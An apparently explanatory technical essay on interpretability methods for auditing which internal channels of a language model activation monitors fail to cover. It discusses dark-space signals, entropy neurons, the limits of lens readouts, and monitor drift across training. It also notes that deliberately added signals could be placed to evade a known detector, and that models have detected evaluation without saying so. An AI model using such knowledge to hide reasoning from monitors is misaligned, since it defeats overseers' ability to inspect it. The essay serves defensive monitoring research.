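Patching between tasks is much better evidence. Inserting the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model output February, the 14th month counting from January. Across the three cyclic tasks, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time at the best layer. In the other direction, inserting the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never answered with a month. It also kept 3 and 15 distinct, although both correspond to March.

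So the model adds ordinary numbers first and converts the sum to a month later. Overlap alone could not have shown this, because the model can use directions shared by two subspaces for different things. The patches covered the union of both tasks' subspaces, so they don't prove that the overlapping directions carry the sum. Patching only those directions would test that. The weekday results are also weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to shift the numbering by four to make the predictions fit.

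Feucht and colleagues used the same subspaces to find the neurons that write to them. They searched layer 18 for neurons whose write direction has at least 40% of its length inside the addition subspace, compared with about 6% expected by chance, and found 28, or 0.2% of the layer. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer left it at 86%. Both interventions gave the result expected from the geometric measure.

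Low overlap between two trained subspaces would have been harder to interpret. If the answer needs only four dimensions and the method returns eight, the other four can point almost anywhere and will lower the average overlap. If the model stores the same information twice, separate training runs may also find different copies.

### Combining geometry and intervention

In this table, "high" means well above comparable pairs of trained components, not just above random rotation. "Effect" means the result of removing the signal before it reaches the component that reads it.

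| Score or overlap | Effect | Most likely conclusion | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clear, and absent in matched controls | The reader uses this channel on these inputs | Try other kinds of text |
| High | Clear, but controls do similar damage | The model is fragile, or the intervention is too broad | Remove less, on one path only |
| High | None, and the signal hardly varies | The weights permit a channel that these inputs don't use | Look for text that activates it |
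| High | None, though the signal varies | A backup or a parallel writer hides the effect, or the reader ignores the signal here | Freeze later components and remove similar writers together |
| Low | Clear, and absent in matched controls | The channel is narrow or has low gain | Score single directions |
| Low | Clear only when patching a trained direction | The patch may have opened a route the model doesn't use | Patch only the part the reader can read |
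| Low | None | There is no evidence of a channel on these inputs | Check for backups before ruling one out |

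## Looking for channels that a monitor does not see

A monitor measures a model's activations while the model runs and reports a property of them, such as which word an intermediate layer favors. Most monitors respond to only part of the residual stream. A channel is hidden from a monitor if later components read information through it that the monitor doesn't detect. "Hidden" doesn't imply intent, and a channel hidden from one monitor can be easy for another to detect.

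Internal monitors matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

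### What a monitor covers

A linear probe computes v·x for one direction v, so changing the stream in a direction orthogonal to v doesn't affect its result. A summary of the k largest principal components covers only those k directions. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for each token. Nearly every direction affects the logits somewhat, so the lens's coverage depends on a cut-off, such as excluding the 5% of directions that affect the logits least.

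On average, a randomly oriented monitor covers k/d of the coupling between two components, where d is the dimension of the stream. The table gives this share for a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

| Monitor | Directions covered | Share of coupling covered by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 1 | 0.02% |
| The 50 largest principal components | 50 | 1.2% |
| Logit lens without the weakest 5% of directions | 3,891 | 95% |

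Any single probe misses nearly all of a model's internal communication, and most of what it misses is unrelated to what the probe is meant to detect. Auditors therefore have to find the few channels worth testing.

### A coverage audit

Let R be the reader's matrix and W the writer's, prepared as for the composition score. The audit has six steps:

1. Put an orthonormal basis of the monitor's directions in the columns of V, and let P = VVᵀ.
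2. Split the product into a visible and a hidden part: RW = RPW + R(I − P)W.
3. Compute the coverage, which is the visible part's share of the coupling, and the hidden coupling H²:

   coverage = tr((RW)ᵀ RPW) / ‖RW‖²

   H² = ‖R(I − P)W‖² / (‖R‖² ‖W‖²)

4. Compare both numbers with a baseline, and rank the pairs by H².
5. For the highest-ranked pairs, record the hidden signal R(I − P)w on real text, where w is the writer's output. Check whether it varies and whether the monitor's own readings predict it.
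6. Remove the hidden part of the writer's output from that reader's input alone, and measure what changes, using controls that remove as much variance.

Replacing P with I − P in the coverage formula gives the hidden share, so coverage and the hidden share always add up to 1. Both can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if the visible and hidden parts partly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 through the visible directions and −0.4 through the hidden ones, for a total of 0.1. The coverage is then 500% and the hidden share is −400%. H² is more useful for ranking because it measures the coupling that would remain after deleting the monitored directions. It also keeps weakly coupled pairs off the top of the list, even when all their coupling is hidden.

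The audit adds little computation to a survey of composition scores. For keys, the small matrix X = W_Kᵀ W_O in the factored formula becomes X − (W_Kᵀ V)(Vᵀ W_O), and everything else stays the same.

Averaging P over all orientations gives (k/d)·I, so the chance level for coverage is k/d. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) uses the same chance level for single matrices. Its relative subspace fraction is the share of a matrix's squared norm inside a k-dimensional subspace, divided by k/d. A value of 2 means twice the share expected by chance, but Ruscio and Thompson point out that for 50 directions out of 4,096, this is only 2.4% of the total squared norm.

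As with the composition score, other trained pairs with the same route and layer distance are a better baseline than random orientation. Another possible baseline replaces the monitor with random subspaces that match the activations' covariance.

The prediction test in step 5 is necessary because a writer can put the same information in two places. If it writes a flag along both a visible and a hidden direction, the monitor already picks up the flag, even though half the signal lies outside its subspace. A hidden signal meets the definition only if it can't be predicted from the monitor's readings.

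### When 94% coverage is not enough

Suppose a writer and a reader in a 768-dimensional stream share two perpendicular directions, and their other directions don't align at all. The first direction carries 0.5 of the writer's squared gain and 0.6 of the reader's, so it contributes 0.30 to C². The second carries 0.2 and 0.1, so it contributes 0.02. A probe that covers only the first direction has coverage of 0.30/0.32, or 94%.

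The remaining 6% is still a strong channel, with an H² of 0.02, which is 15 times the chance value of C² for an entire pair. A simple message also requires very little signal. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, for instance, the signal that determines which name a name mover avoids is essentially a choice between first and second position. If the second direction carries a flag like that and the first carries something harmless, the probe misses the flag.

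Coverage also changes when it accounts for the activations. If the writer's input varies four times as much on the hidden route as on the visible one, the hidden contribution grows 16-fold, from 0.02 to 0.32, and coverage falls to 48%. If the visible signal is constant, the probe picks up none of the variation that passes between the two components. Weighting W by the covariance of the writer's inputs, as before, makes the audit account for these differences in variation.

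### The dark space

The best-studied case is a set of directions that the logit lens largely misses. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) took the SVD of the unembedding matrix in three Llama 2 models and labeled as "dark" the 5% of input directions with the smallest singular values. Projecting the reading and writing matrices onto these directions showed that some heads and MLPs write there heavily. These components might have been useless, with training having moved their output to where it would not interfere, so Cancedda tested whether the model needed these signals.

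In the 13-billion-parameter model, Cancedda filtered the output of the layer 3 MLP, keeping progressively more of the unembedding's singular directions, starting with those with the largest singular values. Prediction error stayed high until the last 5% of directions were included. This MLP writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token. Many heads attend to that token when there is no useful information to copy from other tokens, a pattern called an attention sink. A dark vector suits this purpose because copying it to other positions barely changes the predicted words.

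To find out whether dark signals at other tokens mattered too, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the stream between text samples. The first token is the same in every sample, so the swap left its vector unchanged. Restoring the dark directions now made no special difference. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, restoring them mattered again. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark space is the attention sink. The original idea was that models might keep long-range information there to avoid interfering with the prediction of the next word.

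The attention sink is barely a channel by the definition used here. It affects where heads attend, but its vector is the same on every input, so it carries no information about the text.

### Scrambling the dark space in newer models

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something closer to the original idea. They intervened at every token except the first in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models have 4,096 stream dimensions, of which 205 count as dark.

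Their main test used passages that contradict what the model has learned, such as one naming the wrong actor as the star of *Crocodile Dundee*. They measured how often the model assigned the passage's answer a higher probability than the answer it had learned. In layers 20–23, they shuffled the dark parts of the stream vectors among the token positions of each text and restored each vector's original length. As a control, they shuffled the parts along directions from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, using enough directions to damage predictions of ordinary text as much as the dark shuffle did. They also tested stored facts with three sets of yes/no questions that had no passage.

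| Model | Test | Unaltered | Dark directions shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Passage preferred, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | Passage preferred, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stored facts, three sets | 0.95–1.00 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passage preferred, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passage preferred, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
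| Llama-3.1-8B | Stored facts, three sets | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark directions made the model neglect the passage but keep its own factual knowledge, while the control mostly damaged that knowledge. General damage can't explain that pattern. The effect in Llama was in the same direction but much weaker, at least in layers 16–19, where the preference for the passage in NQ-Swap fell to 0.54 in Llama and 0.30 in Qwen.

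The effect in Qwen3-8B also grew steadily with the number of directions shuffled. Shuffling 32, 64 and 128 in layers 20–23 lowered the preference on NQ-Swap to 0.76, 0.63 and 0.37. Without the passage, the model's stored answer and an unrelated but plausible one became more likely by almost the same amount, so the model didn't specifically revert to its stored answer.

The control for Qwen3-8B needed 2,648 directions to match the damage, 13 times the dark space's 205, so the two interventions differ in size as well as location. A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. The researchers showed the model 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, and swapped the dark parts between sequences. When the swap started between layers 4 and 20, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the repeated half fell almost to zero, while the control left it largely intact. In two of those layer windows, the control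 also used exactly 205 directions. Llama's accuracy dropped less, but still more than it did under the control.

These results conflict with Cancedda's swap experiment less than they seem to. Cancedda measured average error on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that this average was close to normal in most layers. Most ordinary words don't depend on copying or following a passage, so the average is a poor measure of either, and an audit that measured only the average would have missed this channel.

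The experiments don't identify which components write or read the signal. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that it steers attention heads. Some of the effect might reach the logits directly, without a later component reading the signal, because the shuffled vectors stay in the stream until the end. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, the dark part is about 77% as long as the whole stream vector and supplies 11% of the length of the logit vector. Restoring the original dark part just before the unembedding would remove this direct route. The length of the dark part also shows that dark signals needn't be small, so a monitor based on the largest principal components might cover directions that the logit lens misses.

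### A detector built on the hidden directions

Once researchers have located a hidden channel, they can monitor it. Kuleshova and colleagues divide the length of the dark part of a stream vector by the length of the whole vector. They call this the dark matter ratio and use it to estimate how much the model relies on the supplied text. Their detector, DarkLens, subtracts this ratio from a measure of how strongly the MLPs change the predicted words. A large difference suggests that the model's output makes a claim the supplied text doesn't support.

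DarkLens and twelve other detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that an unsupported response gets a higher score than a supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. DarkLens reached 0.71–0.77 on question answering, and 0.58–0.66 and 0.65–0.71 on two summarization tasks, matching or beating most of the other methods. For Llama-2-7B on question answering, the dark matter ratio alone scored 0.72. The same ratio for middle and random directions scored 0.50 and 0.52, so the useful signal was specific to the dark directions.

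With an AUROC of 0.71, the ratio still misranks nearly three in ten pairs of responses. It also measures only how much of the vector is dark, not what the dark part contains, so it wouldn't distinguish a correct passage from a false one that the model copied faithfully.

### Neurons that act through normalization

A component can also affect the output while its coupling to the unembedding is almost zero. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which have unusually large weights but barely change any logit directly. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding's singular values drop nearly to zero for about the last dozen directions, and these neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Stolfo and colleagues identify the neurons by the share ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖/‖w‖, where w is the neuron's writing vector and the columns of V₀ are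 the directions with the smallest singular values.

The effect occurs because the final layer normalization divides the stream vector by its length. Suppose the vector has length 100 and a neuron adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The new length is about 112, so normalization shrinks every existing signal by about 11%. The ranking of the words stays nearly the same, but the probabilities become more even, which makes the model less confident.

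To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens, once with normalization working as usual and once with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for the six entropy neurons, leaving only a small part of the effect in some of them. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

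The audit misses this case because RW doesn't include the division. Running step 6 twice, once with the divisor free to vary and once with it frozen, fixes this. If the two results differ greatly, the component acts through the length of the stream vector.

These neurons may also affect how a model uses its context. Stolfo and colleagues found that induction heads use them to lower confidence when continuing repeated text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) then examined whether they regulate copying and, according to Kuleshova and colleagues, found that a few of them suppress it. Scrambling dark signals in earlier layers reduced copying instead of increasing it. The dark space therefore seems to contain several channels with different functions, and treating it as one signal would hide this.

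### What readouts in words leave out

The numbers in a readout can contain information that the readout does not display. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that accept images to say in one word whether a picture contained a given object. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything tested, but not the object's exact position. Probes on the two highest logits, usually those for "yes" and "no", mostly recovered things that affect the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture.

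With more of the top logits, probes could also recover the object's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned, and some facts about other objects. Someone who reads only the favored words would miss all of this. Fedzechkina and colleagues also tested the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. With the same number of values, it revealed more about background objects than the final logits did, but a similar amount about the object in question. Because these probes measure only what information is available, an audit still has to test whether later components use it.

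*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which gives each vocabulary word a direction at each layer. It computes each direction by averaging, across a thousand prompts, how a small change in the stream affects the model's present and future outputs. These directions couple with the weights of earlier and later components more broadly than other directions do, so the lens seems to cover an important shared channel. It has surfaced words such as "fake" when a model detected a test without mentioning it in its output. But most of the model's features lie outside the part of the stream that the lens describes, and the model still interprets its input and produces fluent text when that part is suppressed.

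Subspace coverage is misleading for this lens. The lens has more words than the stream has dimensions, so its directions can span the whole stream. If they do, P is the identity and H² is zero for every pair, even though the lens shows only the top few words. A better audit would approximate each stream vector with a few lens directions and count the remainder as hidden.

The same idea works for monitors that have no subspace. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. If x̂ is the rebuilt activation, x − x̂ contains whatever the description lost, along with the second model's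 errors. Giving a reader x̂ instead of x tests whether the reader depends on x − x̂. A small reconstruction error doesn't rule out this dependence, because squared error gives little weight to directions with low variance.

### Tracking channels between checkpoints

Training changes both the components and the directions a monitor covers, so an audit's results apply only to the weights measured. Ruscio and Thompson examined where fine-tuning changes a model in 14 pairs, each consisting of a base model and a version tuned to follow instructions or preferences. They compared each change in the weights with the top 50 principal components of the layer's input and with the 50 directions to which the unembedding responds most. The table gives the average relative subspace fraction, where 1 is the value expected by chance.

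| Matrices changed | Largest input directions | Strongest unembedding directions |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| W_V and the MLP's reading matrices | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| W_O and the MLP's writing matrices | 1.28 | 1.10 |

With 4,096 dimensions, a fraction of 1.10 puts only 1.3% of the change to the writing matrices in the 50 directions that affect the logits most. A vocabulary readout restricted to those directions would miss almost all of the change. Chance alone would give 1.2%, so the low share isn't a sign of concealment. Directions outside the top 50 can also affect the output. When Ruscio and Thompson edited Pythia-410M to suppress particular words, the part of the edit outside the top 50 still lowered those words' log-probability by 1.3 to 1.5 nats, with no measurable harm to other text.

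Query and key changes concentrate in the largest input directions during continued pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Ruscio and Thompson trained three branches of Pythia-410M from the same starting point and found this concentration in all of them, with fractions of 6.9 for continued pretraining, 3.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.7 for preference training. Increased coupling along high-variance directions is therefore an ordinary effect of training. A copy of the model trained for as many steps on ordinary text would be a suitable baseline.

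We can track hidden channels by computing H² for every pair at each checkpoint, once with the original monitor and once with a refitted one. If H² rises only under the original monitor, the channel has probably moved out of the directions that monitor covers, and refitting restores coverage. If H² rises under both, the pair is a candidate for ablation. How soon a monitor needs refitting depends on the stage of training. In Pythia-410M, the overlap between the unembedding's strongest directions at step 1,000 and those at the start was only 0.149, and it changed little afterwards. Fine-tuning mostly preserved the main input directions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with mean cosines of about 0.89 between the principal directions before and after.

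Comparing consecutive checkpoints is better for this than comparing only the first and last. For OLMo-2-7B, the query and key changes from the base model had a fraction of 1.71 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.70 after the preference training that followed. The changes from preference training alone had a fraction of 2.67, which the larger changes from supervised fine-tuning had obscured.

### Where the audit can fail

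Ranking by H² favors strong couplings, so the audit can miss weak signals. A signal with standard deviation 0.1 is easy to read along a direction where the rest of the stream has a standard deviation of 0.01. But the signal makes up roughly 0.001% of the total variance in a 768-dimensional stream with a variance of about 1 in the other directions. Faint signals can matter, as did the narrow ones that ACC++ found in the indirect-object task. A message split among many pairs is also easy to miss, because no single pair stands out.

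A monitor whose coverage is 100% can still miss a nonlinear code. Suppose two visible coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the message is whether they are equal. No weighted sum of the two correlates with the message, so a linear regression cannot detect it. Two MLP neurons can read it if one responds to the sum when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Their outputs add up to 2 if the coordinates are equal and 0 if they differ. Detecting a code like this depends more on how the monitor decodes the coordinates than on which subspace it covers.

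A monitor can also miss a signal by checking the wrong token position. In the induction circuit, the signal is stored at an earlier position until a later head reads it, so a probe on the final token would miss it before then. A relay component can also read a signal from hidden directions and rewrite it in visible ones, or the reverse. The audit needs to include every position from which a reader takes input. Because it treats each direct link separately, it also needs path patching to connect the links. Deliberately added signals are the hardest case, since whoever adds one can choose directions, codes and positions that a known detector misses.

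Anisotropy also produces false alarms. The dark vector at the first token would rank near the top of an audit because it is long, many heads read it, and it barely shows up in the logit lens, yet it never varies. Centering the activations removes this and other constant signals, and the other corrections for shared directions help with signals that vary. Any remaining candidate still needs to be tested by ablation before it counts as a channel.
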